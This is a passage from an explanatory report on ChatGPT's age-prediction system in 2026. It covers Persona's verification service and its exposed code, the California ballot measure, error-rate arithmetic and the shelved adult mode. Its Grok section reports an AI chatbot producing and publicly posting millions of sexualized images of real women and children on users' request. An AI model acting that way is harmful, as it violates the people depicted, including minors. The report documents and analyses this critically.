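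No outside test appears to have confirmed that the deletion happens. The Australian testers found that Persona's results didn't reveal unnecessary personal data, but they assessed its wider privacy and security arrangements by reading documents and interviewing the company. They recommended live testing of those arrangements for any system in use.

Song has said that Persona can also estimate age on the user's own device, as Vaishnavi J had recommended. That would avoid the problem, but OpenAI's deletion period implies that Persona receives the picture when it checks ChatGPT users.

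### The exposed code of February 2026

On 16 February 2026, three security researchers reported that Persona had left 53 megabytes of its website's readable source code, in nearly 2,500 files, on an open server. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that the code showed Persona could perform 269 different checks. These included comparing faces with watchlists, looking for politically prominent people, and searching for news reports that linked someone to terrorism or espionage.

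This alarmed people who had thought they were only proving their age. Song replied that customers choose which of the 269 checks to use, and that a social media company would not need the same ones as an employer running a background check. Persona later added that no customer uses them all. The explanation is plausible, since companies often build one product for many kinds of client, but no one can tell from the code alone which checks a particular client has switched on.

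Neal Harris, Persona's director of security, published the company's account in *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026). The files came from a test server an engineer had set up on 4 February, and Persona shut it down 24 minutes after its security team learnt of the report. Harris wrote that the server held no customer data, passwords or keys, and that anyone who visits Persona's website already downloads the same code in compressed form. He conceded that Persona's policy on such files had been unclear and that the company had no automatic scan to catch them. Persona has since banned them from all public servers and begun blocking requests for them.

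The incident was an embarrassing lapse, but there is no evidence that anyone's selfie or ID leaked. The researchers also found something more relevant to ChatGPT users, a separate Persona service with "openai-watchlistdb" in its address. Public security certificates show it had been running since November 2023. One of the researchers, who writes as vmfunc, pressed Song about it and published their correspondence.

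In *the watchers, pt. 2* (vmfunc, 2026), Song says the service compares a person's name, birth date and country with public sanctions and warning lists. He says it stores nothing and contains "no code references whatsoever to any biometric processing". He also denies that Persona sends data it processes for OpenAI to FinCEN or FINTRAC, the American and Canadian agencies that collect reports of suspicious financial activity. Song backed his statements with a signed declaration. vmfunc published the statements as Persona's position and noted that outsiders could not verify most of them.

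It is unclear whether adults who verify their age for ChatGPT also go through this sanctions check. If they do, false matches would be a concern, because Song acknowledged that more than 99% of Persona's matches on watchlists and lists of political figures are false.

Persona left nine of the researchers' eighteen questions unanswered. The software that looks for fake selfies can label a user high-risk and recommend automatic rejection, and one unanswered question was how often this happens to genuine users. A wrongly flagged adult might look well over 18 and still fail because the software mistakes their selfie for a fake.

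OpenAI appears to have left it to Persona to respond publicly. OpenAI's help pages repeat that OpenAI doesn't receive the images, but don't mention the exposed code or the watchlist service.

Persona's investors caused further distrust. Founders Fund, a venture capital firm co-founded by Peter Thiel, invested in the company. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. Song denied that Persona works with Palantir or the American immigration agency ICE. An investment doesn't give Palantir access to anyone's passport, but some adults will refuse to use Persona because of the connection, and OpenAI's help pages list no other company they can use to get the teen settings removed.

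### Discord's experience

Discord tried Persona with a small number of users early in 2026. Discord told British users, in instructions that Gioino quotes from an archived version, that Persona might keep their information for up to seven days, the same limit that OpenAI gives. Discord promised publicly that in most cases IDs would be deleted immediately. Song told Gioino that Persona had deleted the data as soon as it had processed each check.

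The trial lasted less than a month. Both companies told Gioino that they had ended it before the researchers found Persona's files, although vmfunc lists the end of the trial as one effect of the publication. Persona continued to check ages for OpenAI and the games platform Roblox.

Discord users had reason to be nervous, because in 2025 hackers had obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 people who had complied with Discord's age checks. The hackers breached 5CA, an outside company that worked for Discord, and did not get the IDs from Persona. Discord said the breach affected only people who had contacted its customer support or safety team.

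When people run out of attempts to verify their age, OpenAI also sends them to its support staff. Its promise of deletion within seven days covers what users upload to Persona. An adult who instead sends OpenAI a passport photo in a support message can't assume it will be deleted that soon.

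## OpenAI's child-safety message at Davos and the Grok image controversy, January 2026

When OpenAI announced the rollout of age prediction on 20 January 2026, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had been in the news for nearly three weeks over sexualized pictures of women and children. xAI also owns the social network X, where users could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok's account for an altered version, which Grok then posted publicly.

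### What users had Grok produce

A new editing feature made this very easy, as users only had to type an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). On 31 December, Musk drew attention to the feature by sharing a generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported for the New York Times that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

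Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualized images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had tested ChatGPT the previous summer, arrived at a higher figure. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and classed 12,995 as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The same share of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in those 11 days would be about three million. The Center included images of men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's bikini picture would qualify. The estimate therefore doesn't show how many people had their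 photos altered against their will.

The Center also found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, which suggests a total of about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Judging age from a picture adds uncertainty, especially for older teenagers.

Musk had sued the Center in 2023 over its earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was still pending in January 2026. The New York Times also counted well over a million images, using a narrower definition, so the Center is not the only source for the scale of the problem.

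In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, mostly before the surge. Just over half showed people in minimal clothing. A Google model classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal clothing. Some of the generated images showed children under five. The 30 pictures are 0.15% of the sample, compared with the Center's 0.5%, but the two periods overlap by only four days and the definitions differ.

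Bouchaud also described a thread in which teenage girls had posted pictures of themselves with innocent requests, such as to appear as a ballerina, and other users then asked Grok for sexualized versions.

Age prediction would have done little for these girls, who needed protection from other users, many of whom may have been adults. To protect them, xAI had to restrict what Grok would do with photos of real people.

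### How xAI, regulators and Common Sense Media responded

X's first restriction, on 8 January, limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of pictures. On 14 January, X said it would stop Grok's account from altering photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing for all users, including those who paid. Grok would also block such images wherever they were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

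Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then ignored most requests for bikini images but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks sexual images of children, had found that people used the app to generate such images of children aged 11 to 13.

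X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. It also put much of the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to TechSpot. Britain, France, India, Australia, Malaysia, Brazil and the United States were among the governments that opened investigations, and several countries banned Grok.

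Common Sense Media tested whether Grok could tell when its user was a teenager, a question closer to OpenAI's announcement. Testers used accounts representing teenagers on the app, the website and X. Common Sense Media (2026) announced on 27 January that Grok "does not effectively identify teens". Teenagers could easily reach the full adult version, including companion characters designed for erotic role play. Even with Kids Mode switched on, Grok produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas. Robbie Torney, who leads the group's AI assessments, called Grok "among the worst we've seen".

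The announcement doesn't give the number of test accounts or an error rate, so it doesn't show how often Grok would fail to recognize a teenager. Common Sense Media also had a conflict of interest, because it had become OpenAI's partner on a California ballot measure earlier that month. However, the partnership does not seem to have made the group lenient towards OpenAI. In October 2026 it called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

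### What OpenAI said at Davos

At the World Economic Forum, OpenAI's main public statement about children came from Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. He gave an interview to Siddharth Zarabi of the Indian magazine Business Today and Rajdeep Sardesai of India Today TV on 19 January, the day before the age-prediction announcement, according to Business Today's *AI Ethics And Regulation* (2026).

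Business Today's *WEF Davos 2026* (2026) quotes Lehane as calling child safety "a major priority" and saying OpenAI was introducing age verification, models for under-18s, parental controls and a ban on companion-style bots for children. He also said the company strongly supported global safety standards. The article's headline and introduction contrast these remarks with the outrage over Grok, but none of Lehane's quoted words mention Grok or xAI, so the contrast appears to be the magazine's.

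By speaking of "age verification", Lehane made the new system sound stricter than it was, since OpenAI would only estimate most users' ages.

Other sources from Davos say little about child safety. Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026) covers another of Lehane's appearances that Monday and reports only on hardware. On Thursday he had breakfast with Alex Heath, who writes the newsletter Sources, and their published conversation was about advertising and OpenAI's rivals. Sam Altman did not attend the forum, according to Sources' *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*. On 21 January, OpenAI (2026) announced a programme to bring its products into national education systems, and briefly mentioned "age-appropriate model behavior" and Common Sense Media as a partner in teaching AI literacy.

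Altman brought up Grok that week in an argument with Musk on X. Musk had told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT, citing deaths linked to the chatbot. Altman replied by pointing to deaths involving Tesla's Autopilot and to Grok's nonconsensual sexual images, according to Firstpost's *‘Don’t let your loved ones use ChatGPT’* (2026). Nothing in the article suggests that he presented age prediction as the answer to Grok.

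OpenAI was already testing its age-prediction system before Grok began producing the images in large numbers, so Grok could not have prompted the company to build it. OpenAI may still have welcomed the comparison with Grok.

### The California ballot measure

While Lehane was promoting child safety in Switzerland, OpenAI was also trying to write it into California law. The effort followed Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of Assembly Bill 1064 on 13 October 2025. The bill, sponsored by Common Sense Media, would have required companion chatbots to meet basic safety requirements before companies could offer them to minors. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

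California also lets citizens put proposed laws directly to voters. A week after the veto, the bill's supporters filed a ballot initiative that reused much of the bill's language, as MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* explains. OpenAI responded with an initiative of its own, which CalMatters (2026) found "largely reflected existing law". If both passed, the one with more votes would win.

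On 9 January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The act would have required chatbot companies to use technology to estimate users' age ranges and apply protective settings to anyone under 18. Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the merged text, also listed a ban on advertising aimed at children, alerts to parents when a child shows signs of self-harm, and independent audits reported to the state's attorney general. Its summary mentions no minimum accuracy for the age estimates.

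OpenAI would have had little work to do to meet the age requirement, since it announced a system of this kind 11 days later. A competitor whose chatbot could not identify teenagers, as Common Sense Media found with Grok, would have had much more to do.

The merger also removed a clause that would have let parents and children sue large AI companies when chatbots caused harm, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news. Instead, the attorney general would have enforced the measure through investigations and financial penalties. The concession was valuable to OpenAI, which the Raines and several other families were already suing.

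Other child-safety campaigners soon objected. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, which had both sponsored state technology laws, wrote to lawmakers that the measure would exempt AI companies from protections California already had. Their main complaint, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, was that the definition of "severe harms" left out mental or emotional distress caused by companion chatbots. The groups feared this would shield companies from liability for damage to children's mental health. They also warned that the measure could weaken existing age and privacy protections.

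More than two dozen organizations, including the Center for Humane Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, signed another letter, according to a Decrypt article republished by MEXC. They wanted OpenAI to dissolve its ballot committee and leave the matter to the legislature. Like CITED, they thought the measure defined harm too narrowly, and they also argued that it restricted families' ability to bring claims.

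John Bennett of CITED also objected that lawmakers would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure once voters had approved it. Ballotpedia notes that, by default, Californian lawmakers cannot amend a successful initiative without voter approval, so the two-thirds rule was more flexible than the default. But it was still a serious obstacle for a law about chatbots, which change every few months. If an ordinary bill requiring age estimation lets through too many minors, lawmakers can tighten it by a simple majority the following year.

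Common Sense Media did not answer these points directly. It told KQED that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country, "whether it's passed by the voters or the legislature". Its chief executive, James Steyer, had presented the deal as strategic, and he and Lehane said from the start that they might withdraw the measure if lawmakers acted quickly. Bennett found this tactic puzzling, because campaigners who want to pressure a legislature usually begin with an extremely strong proposal.

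The measure never reached the voters. In February, after meeting its critics, the sponsors put it on hold and turned to the legislature. OpenAI pledged $10 million to a coalition supporting the legislative effort and was the coalition's only funder as of April. Some of the children's groups the coalition approached said they had not known of OpenAI's role, and at least two left when they found out.

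On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed an OpenAI-backed chatbot law named after Adam Raine. Companies that fail to act can face legal liability under the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's support as a change in its approach to state regulation.

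### Setting a standard or managing its reputation

OpenAI may have campaigned because it had adopted a safeguard and wanted the rest of the industry to do the same. Its record on age checks fits this reading, since it began testing its age-prediction model before the Grok controversy and then backed a measure that would have made age estimation compulsory for itself and its competitors. In June 2026, before a G7 summit in France, OpenAI called for international collaboration on youth safety and wrote that companies have a responsibility to build in safeguards by default. A company that believes in a safeguard would want its competitors to use it too, so the heavier burden the rules would have placed on rivals does not make the proposal insincere.

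The other view is that OpenAI was improving its image while it prepared to offer adult content. In December 2025, OpenAI's Fidji Simo said adult mode should arrive in the first quarter of 2026 if the company got age estimation right, according to *OpenAI aims to perfect age-prediction before launching adult mode in ChatGPT* (2026). In its January announcement, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards for teenagers also let it "treat adults like adults". Lehane's quoted remarks at Davos covered only the protections for children. But OpenAI was not hiding its plans for adults, which Altman had announced in October.

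The company also had political reasons to talk about children. On the day of his Davos interview, Lehane published an essay advising candidates in that year's American midterm elections (Jones, 2026, *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*). *Special Edition*, which he wrote in a personal capacity, recommended age verification, time limits and no companion bots for children, all within a single national safety standard. If it replaced state rules, a single standard would also spare OpenAI from following different ones in each state. Lehane later told Semafor that children's safety was "the issue the public most cares about".

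The history of the ballot measure is better evidence of OpenAI's motives than its plans for adult mode, since the company could want both to protect minors and to sell more to adults. OpenAI opposed Common Sense Media's bill in 2025, answered the group's ballot initiative with one that added little to existing law, and joined the group only when both proposals were heading for the ballot. The merged version required age checks, which OpenAI was already introducing, but dropped families' right to sue, which could have cost it a great deal. OpenAI seems to have been setting a standard only where it was ready to meet one, and otherwise protecting itself.

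OpenAI's support for the September law complicates that judgement, since the law exposes chatbot companies to liability. By then the groups OpenAI needed as allies had criticized it for months, so it may have changed its mind or accepted the best terms it could get.

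## The model's errors: minors missed and adults wrongly flagged

### The figures reported in March 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have published an error rate for its age-prediction model. The figures in circulation come from two newspaper reports from March 2026. Both were mainly about adult mode, a setting for erotic text conversations that OpenAI was planning at the time.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model had at times mistaken minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. Futurism attributes the error rate to the newspaper's sources. OpenAI had postponed adult mode earlier that month, before the Journal's report appeared.

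The Financial Times reported on 25 March that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. Accounts of that story differ slightly on the error rate. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives approximately 10% and attributes the figure to internal testing, while Business Today (2026) gives "over 10%". "Over 10%" would fit the Journal's 12%, so the Financial Times and the Journal may have heard about the same test.

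The Journal's figure is a miss rate, meaning that the model classed as adults about 12 of every 100 minors it assessed. Keegan describes it the same way in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. Neither Keegan nor The Decoder says when the rate was measured, how many accounts were included, or how OpenAI knew the users' real ages. The phrase "at times" suggests that the rate varied, which is plausible because OpenAI had been testing and adjusting the model since late 2025.

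The results depend heavily on the ages of the minors tested. In the Australian trial, Persona's selfie software did far worse on 17-year-olds than on 15-year-olds. OpenAI's 12% could likewise come from a fairly good model tested on older teenagers or a fairly poor one tested on 13-year-olds.

### Why 12% of minors is not 12% of users

The Next Web took the 10% to mean that "roughly one in ten users could be misclassified", which is a different and much larger claim. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* puts ChatGPT's claimed weekly users at more than a billion by September 2026, so 900 million is a reasonable assumption for that March. One in ten of those users would be 90 million people, whereas 12% of 100 million minors is 12 million.

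A model that misclassified one user in ten would also be almost useless. If 100 million of the 900 million users were minors, OpenAI could class every user as an adult and be wrong about only 11% of them. That error rate is barely higher than the one The Next Web describes, yet OpenAI would have missed every minor. Engineers therefore report the two kinds of error separately when one group is much larger than the other.

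If the model classed 12 million minors and nearly all of the 800 million adults as adults, minors would make up about 1.5% of the people using the adult version, not 12%.

The 12% is also not enough to judge the model's quality without the share of adults it wrongly flags. If OpenAI flagged 88% of all accounts at random, it would still miss only 12% of the minors, but it would put about 700 million adults under teen settings. Neither newspaper's figure, as other outlets report it, includes the share of adults wrongly flagged.

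### How many minors got the adult version

The estimate of 12 million depends on the figure of 100 million, which is also second-hand. That figure is plausible, since it would make minors about one in nine of ChatGPT's users. But OpenAI can't count its under-18 users directly, because some of them have given a false birth date. A count of the accounts it has identified as minors' would leave out the minors it missed and include some adults. It is also unclear whether the 100 million includes children under 13, who aren't supposed to have accounts.

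Even if both numbers are right, 12 million may overstate how many minors got the adult version, because teenagers who state their true age get teen settings even when the model misclassifies them as adults.

Suppose half of the 100 million had given their true age. If the model missed 12% of each half, 6 million minors would have been using the adult version, and the other 6 million errors would have had no effect.

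The reduction could easily be smaller, though. A user's stated age is one of the model's signals, so the model should make fewer mistakes about teenagers who give their real age. If it missed only 2% of them, they would make up 1 million of the 12 million errors. The other 11 million would come from the 50 million who had claimed to be adults. The miss rate for that group, which OpenAI most needs the model to find, would be 22%, well above the overall 12%.

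A third possibility is that OpenAI tested the model only on teenagers whose ages it already knew, with their stated ages hidden from the model. That would be a sensible test, but teenagers who lie about their age may behave differently from those who don't, so the rate for them could be higher or lower than 12%.

The Decoder warned that the error rate could give millions of teenagers access to erotic chats, but OpenAI had not launched that feature, and the errors were among the reasons against launching it. In March 2026, a minor the model missed got the ordinary adult version of ChatGPT, without the extra limits on violent role play, risky challenges and extreme dieting. The lack of those limits might make no difference to a 17-year-old asking about chemistry, but it could matter a great deal to a 13-year-old with an eating disorder.

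### How many of the flagged accounts belong to adults

Because ChatGPT has far more adult users than minors, even a low error rate among adults produces a large number of wrongly flagged people. The share of flagged accounts that belong to adults is:

adults' share = (f × A) ÷ (f × A + (1 − m) × M)

Here *A* is the number of adults, *M* the number of minors, *f* the share of adults the model wrongly flags, and *m* the share of minors it misses. The calculations below use 800 million adults, 100 million minors and the reported 12% miss rate, so the model correctly flags 88 million minors. The values of *f* are assumptions, because OpenAI has not disclosed the actual rate.

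| Assumed share of adults wrongly flagged | Adults flagged | Minors flagged | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 million | 88 million | 8% |
| 2% | 16 million | 88 million | 15% |
| 5% | 40 million | 88 million | 31% |
| 11% | 88 million | 88 million | 50% |

If the model wrongly flagged 5% of adults, nearly a third of the accounts it flagged would belong to adults. If it wrongly flagged 11%, half would.

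An assumption of 5% is plausible. In Zhang and colleagues' test on artificial Chinese dialogues, the best method wrongly flagged about 6% of adults and missed 10% of minors. If OpenAI's model had those error rates, it would wrongly flag 48 million adults, who would make up 35% of the flagged accounts. But OpenAI's model uses different evidence and is applied to a different mix of people, so it could do considerably better or worse.

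The table also includes minors who had already given their true age. OpenAI doesn't need the model to identify them, so users who said they were adults are a better test of its value. If half of the minors had given their true age, 50 million minors would remain in this group. With the same 12% miss rate and the assumed 5% rate for adults, the model would flag 44 million minors and 40 million adults. Nearly half of the users it moved to teen settings despite their stated age would be adults.

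Whether the share of adults wrongly flagged is acceptable depends on what happens to them. An adult who loses access to violent role play but can restore it with a selfie suffers a fairly small harm. The same share of errors would be indefensible if OpenAI closed every flagged account.

### What moving the threshold would do

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, as the earlier example with ten accounts showed. At ChatGPT's scale, each further reduction in one error causes a larger increase in the other.

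Suppose the model's scores form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for minors and one for adults, with minors scoring higher on average. Suppose also that at one threshold the model misses 12% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults. Those two rates determine how far apart the curves are, and therefore the error rates at every other threshold. Real scores would not follow these curves exactly, so only the general pattern applies to ChatGPT.

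| Threshold | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 31 million (31%) | 8 million (1%) | 10% |
| High | 12 million (12%) | 40 million (5%) | 31% |
| Low | 5 million (5%) | 96 million (12%) | 50% |
| Very low | 1 million (1%) | 248 million (31%) | 71% |

Going from the very high threshold to the high one catches 19 million more minors and flags 32 million more adults, or fewer than two adults for each additional minor. The next step flags eight adults for each additional minor. The last flags 38, because the remaining minors look so much like adults that the model can catch them only by flagging huge numbers of adults.

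No threshold here gives both a miss rate of 12% and a false-flag rate of 1%, the combination in the first row of the earlier table. That would take a model that separates the two groups further. If OpenAI announced that it had cut missed minors from 12% to 5%, it might have improved the model, or it might only have lowered the threshold and accepted more than twice as many wrongly flagged adults. Outsiders would need both rates to tell which.

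OpenAI says it prefers the "safer experience" when it is unsure, which is a reason to set a lower threshold. Its business interests partly favor a higher one, since adults who find ChatGPT suddenly restricted may leave. Each wrongly flagged adult on a plan with ads also costs OpenAI some advertising revenue because, according to its help page, it shows no ads on accounts in the under-18 version.

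### Complaints from wrongly flagged adults

The main press evidence that the model wrongly flags adults is TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, published after the January 2026 announcement. It reports that "more than a few" adult subscribers had been given teen settings, and that the problem dated back to OpenAI's first tests a couple of months earlier. According to TechRadar, new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage topics could all lead to a flag, even for someone who had long paid for the expensive Pro plan. These causes are a reasonable guess from the signals OpenAI names, but TechRadar gives no data to support them.

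The two Reddit users whom TechRadar quotes object mostly to the remedy, a selfie check. One called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies". The other threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI ever asked for a selfie, which suggests that it hadn't yet. That user understood the company's reasons but wanted a less invasive method. Some of the resentment of the selfie check may come from people whom the model never flagged.

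TechRadar doesn't count the complaints, and a count wouldn't have revealed the error rate, because nobody knows how often wrongly flagged adults complain. For example, 800 Reddit posts from wrongly flagged adults could mean that the model had flagged 8 million of them and one in 10,000 posted, or that it had flagged 40 million and one in 50,000 posted. If ChatGPT had 800 million adult users, the error rate would be 1% in the first case and 5% in the second.

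Many adults wrongly flagged as minors have little reason to complain. Someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets and recipes may never run into a teen limit, and might be glad to see no ads. Others will verify their age or switch to another chatbot without saying anything. The people who post complaints are more likely to be heavy users who noticed the limits at once, such as novelists with violent plots. Complaints are therefore useful mainly for learning what goes wrong for such users.

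Figures on appeals would be better evidence. Persona reports the result of each check to OpenAI, so the company should know how many flagged users have proved they are adults. OpenAI doesn't give that number on its help page, where it says only that age prediction "is not perfect".

Even a count of successful appeals would leave out wrongly flagged adults who never tried to verify their age, who tried and failed, or whose accounts weren't eligible. The true number of wrongly flagged adults could therefore be several times higher. The count would also include some minors, since the selfie software can mistake a 17-year-old for an adult. To measure the number of wrongly flagged adults properly, OpenAI would have to establish the ages of a random sample of flagged users, including those who hadn't appealed. Doing the same for a random sample of users the model had classed as adults would give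 an estimate of the missed minors.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since March 2026

When OpenAI announced the rollout in January, it promised to track it closely and keep improving the model's accuracy. According to Business Today, OpenAI repeated the promise to improve in its reply to the Financial Times and said the system performed in line with industry standards. It does not seem to have published accuracy figures after either statement.

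OpenAI has had several natural occasions to publish accuracy figures. In July 2026, its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) listed age prediction among the past year's safeguards without an accuracy figure. OpenAI was willing to publish other statistics about its teenage users, since the same post reported that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. Unless OpenAI counted only users who had stated their age, that statistic also depends to some extent on age prediction, because it would leave out teenagers whom the model takes for adults.

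In August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced new tests for under-18 users in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The tests measure how well the models handle difficult requests about self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content, and age-restricted goods and services. Because they assume that ChatGPT already treats the user as a minor, a model could pass all of them even if millions of teenagers were using the adult version.

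In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media pointed out that OpenAI had not published how often the system wrongly flags adults (the false-positive rate) or misses minors (the false-negative rate). He added that the system "doesn't detect anywhere near 100 percent of teens". He cited the reporting on adult mode to support this, so his remark is not separate evidence of the error rate. Josh Golin of Fairplay also doubted that the system would reliably identify young people, and complained that ChatGPT for Teens had no accountability mechanism.

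Common Sense Media then tested the model with accounts registered as adults. In seven days the model moved none of them to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13. The result is worrying, but it comes from several accounts created for the test and doesn't establish the error rate for ordinary users.

A company has good reasons to be cautious about publishing error rates. A detailed breakdown could help teenagers avoid detection, for instance if it showed that the model rarely flags accounts in their first week. Lawyers in the suits against OpenAI would also quote any miss rate. But one overall rate for each kind of error would give teenagers almost no help, so legal risk is the more convincing explanation for keeping even those two numbers private, though the press has already reported one of them.

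### Comparisons with other systems

OpenAI's claim to meet industry standards would be easier to assess if the industry had a common test for age prediction. Lueks and colleagues found no clear data on how effective such systems are, and Meta's count of the accounts it moved doesn't include an error rate. TechRadar reports that adults have also complained of being taken for minors by YouTube's and Instagram's systems, but those complaints have the same weakness as those about ChatGPT.

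The closest published result is from Zhang and colleagues, whose best method had a 10% miss rate. That rate is barely comparable with the 12% reported for OpenAI, because they tested the method on artificial dialogues. A model that missed 12% of real teenagers, many of whom had given a false birth date, might be a greater technical achievement.

NIST runs a common test for facial age estimation. Error rates for 17-year-olds varied so widely between programs that one in line with the industry could be good or very poor.

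## Adult mode: promised, delayed and shelved

OpenAI had been considering erotica for adults for well over a year before Sam Altman promised it. The first Model Spec raised the idea in May 2024. Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, said OpenAI wanted to start a conversation about whether its products should always ban erotic text and nude images. She ruled out deepfakes and said the company was not "trying now to create AI porn", according to Michigan Public (2024). In February 2025, OpenAI relaxed the Model Spec to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts, as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025).

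### The promise and the delays

On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote on X that in December, as OpenAI expanded its age checks, it would "allow even more, like erotica for verified adults". Several people told Semafor that he hadn't planned the remark and that it surprised the company's own PR team (*OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT*, 2025). Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a group of outside researchers to advise it and help define healthy interactions with AI "for all ages" (OpenAI, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025).

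The entrepreneur Mark Cuban immediately predicted that the plan would backfire because parents would not trust the age gate and would move their children to other chatbots, Fortune (2025) reported. Jenny Kim, a lawyer at Boies Schiller Flexner, told the BBC that OpenAI was "using people like guinea pigs". Altman replied that erotica was just one example of giving adults more freedom and had attracted far more attention than he expected.

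Sam Altman had promised adult mode for December, when OpenAI was still testing its age-prediction model in a few countries. At a briefing that month, Fidji Simo moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026 and made it conditional on age prediction working well enough, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's adult mode is coming*.

OpenAI announced the rollout of age prediction in January, and by late February text for a setting called "Naughty chats" had appeared in the code of ChatGPT's Android app. But in early March the company postponed adult mode again, this time without giving a new date. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as the model's intelligence and personality. The company still believed in treating adults like adults, but "getting the experience right will take more time", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for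 ChatGPT*.

By 26 March, OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research before deciding on any product, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that the existing limits on erotica remained. OpenAI does not appear to have revived the plan by early December 2026.

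### What adult mode would have offered

Adult mode would have allowed sexual conversations in text but no explicit images, audio or video. An OpenAI spokesperson called the planned output smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. According to text in the Android app, the setting would let ChatGPT use "spicier, adult-themed language, when you ask".

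Leaving out images ruled out digitally undressing strangers in photos, the harm for which Grok had become notorious. It did much less to prevent emotional attachment, which people can form through words alone.

### Whether a prediction would have been enough

OpenAI never published the final rule for who could turn on adult mode. It could have opened the mode to anyone the age-prediction model classed as an adult, or required everyone to verify their age with a selfie or an ID.

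Some press accounts assumed that an age prediction alone would be enough to give a user access to adult mode. TechRadar described the model as the gatekeeper, and The Next Web wrote that OpenAI relied on prediction "rather than hard identity checks". The Decoder assumed that any minor the model missed could reach erotic chats. None of them quotes OpenAI as promising access on that basis.

OpenAI's own wording suggests that adult mode would require users to verify their age. Altman's post promised erotica to "verified adults", but that is not conclusive, because Chris Lehane also used "age verification" at Davos for a system that mostly estimates age. Android Authority's *ChatGPT's 'Naughty chats' toggle is the first step towards its pornification* (2026) reports better evidence from the app, where the description of the new setting came with a notice that "some settings require age verification".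 A month later, Business Today, drawing on the Financial Times, wrote that the feature would probably require users to verify that they were over 18.

OpenAI's October statement to Nolan fits either rule. The company repeated its default for doubtful cases and said it would give adults ways to prove their age "to unlock adult capabilities". This leaves open whether adults whom the model had confidently recognized would also have needed to prove their age.

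It is therefore more likely that adult mode would have required a verified age, at least by February 2026. But the code was unfinished, and OpenAI could have changed the rule before launch.

If everyone had been required to verify their age, the age-prediction model would hardly have affected which minors got erotica, because a teenager who passed ChatGPT's Persona check would have overridden the prediction. The table compares three possible gates under four assumptions: the model misses 12% of minors at every age, the rate reported in March; Persona passes minors at the same rate as in the Australian trial, where the testers added no safety margin above 18; the two errors are independent; and the teenager tries every available route.

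| Rule for turning on adult mode | Chance that a 15-year-old gets in | Chance that a 17-year-old gets in |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts an adult, or the user passes a selfie check | 21% | 59% |
| The user passes a selfie check | 10% | 53% |
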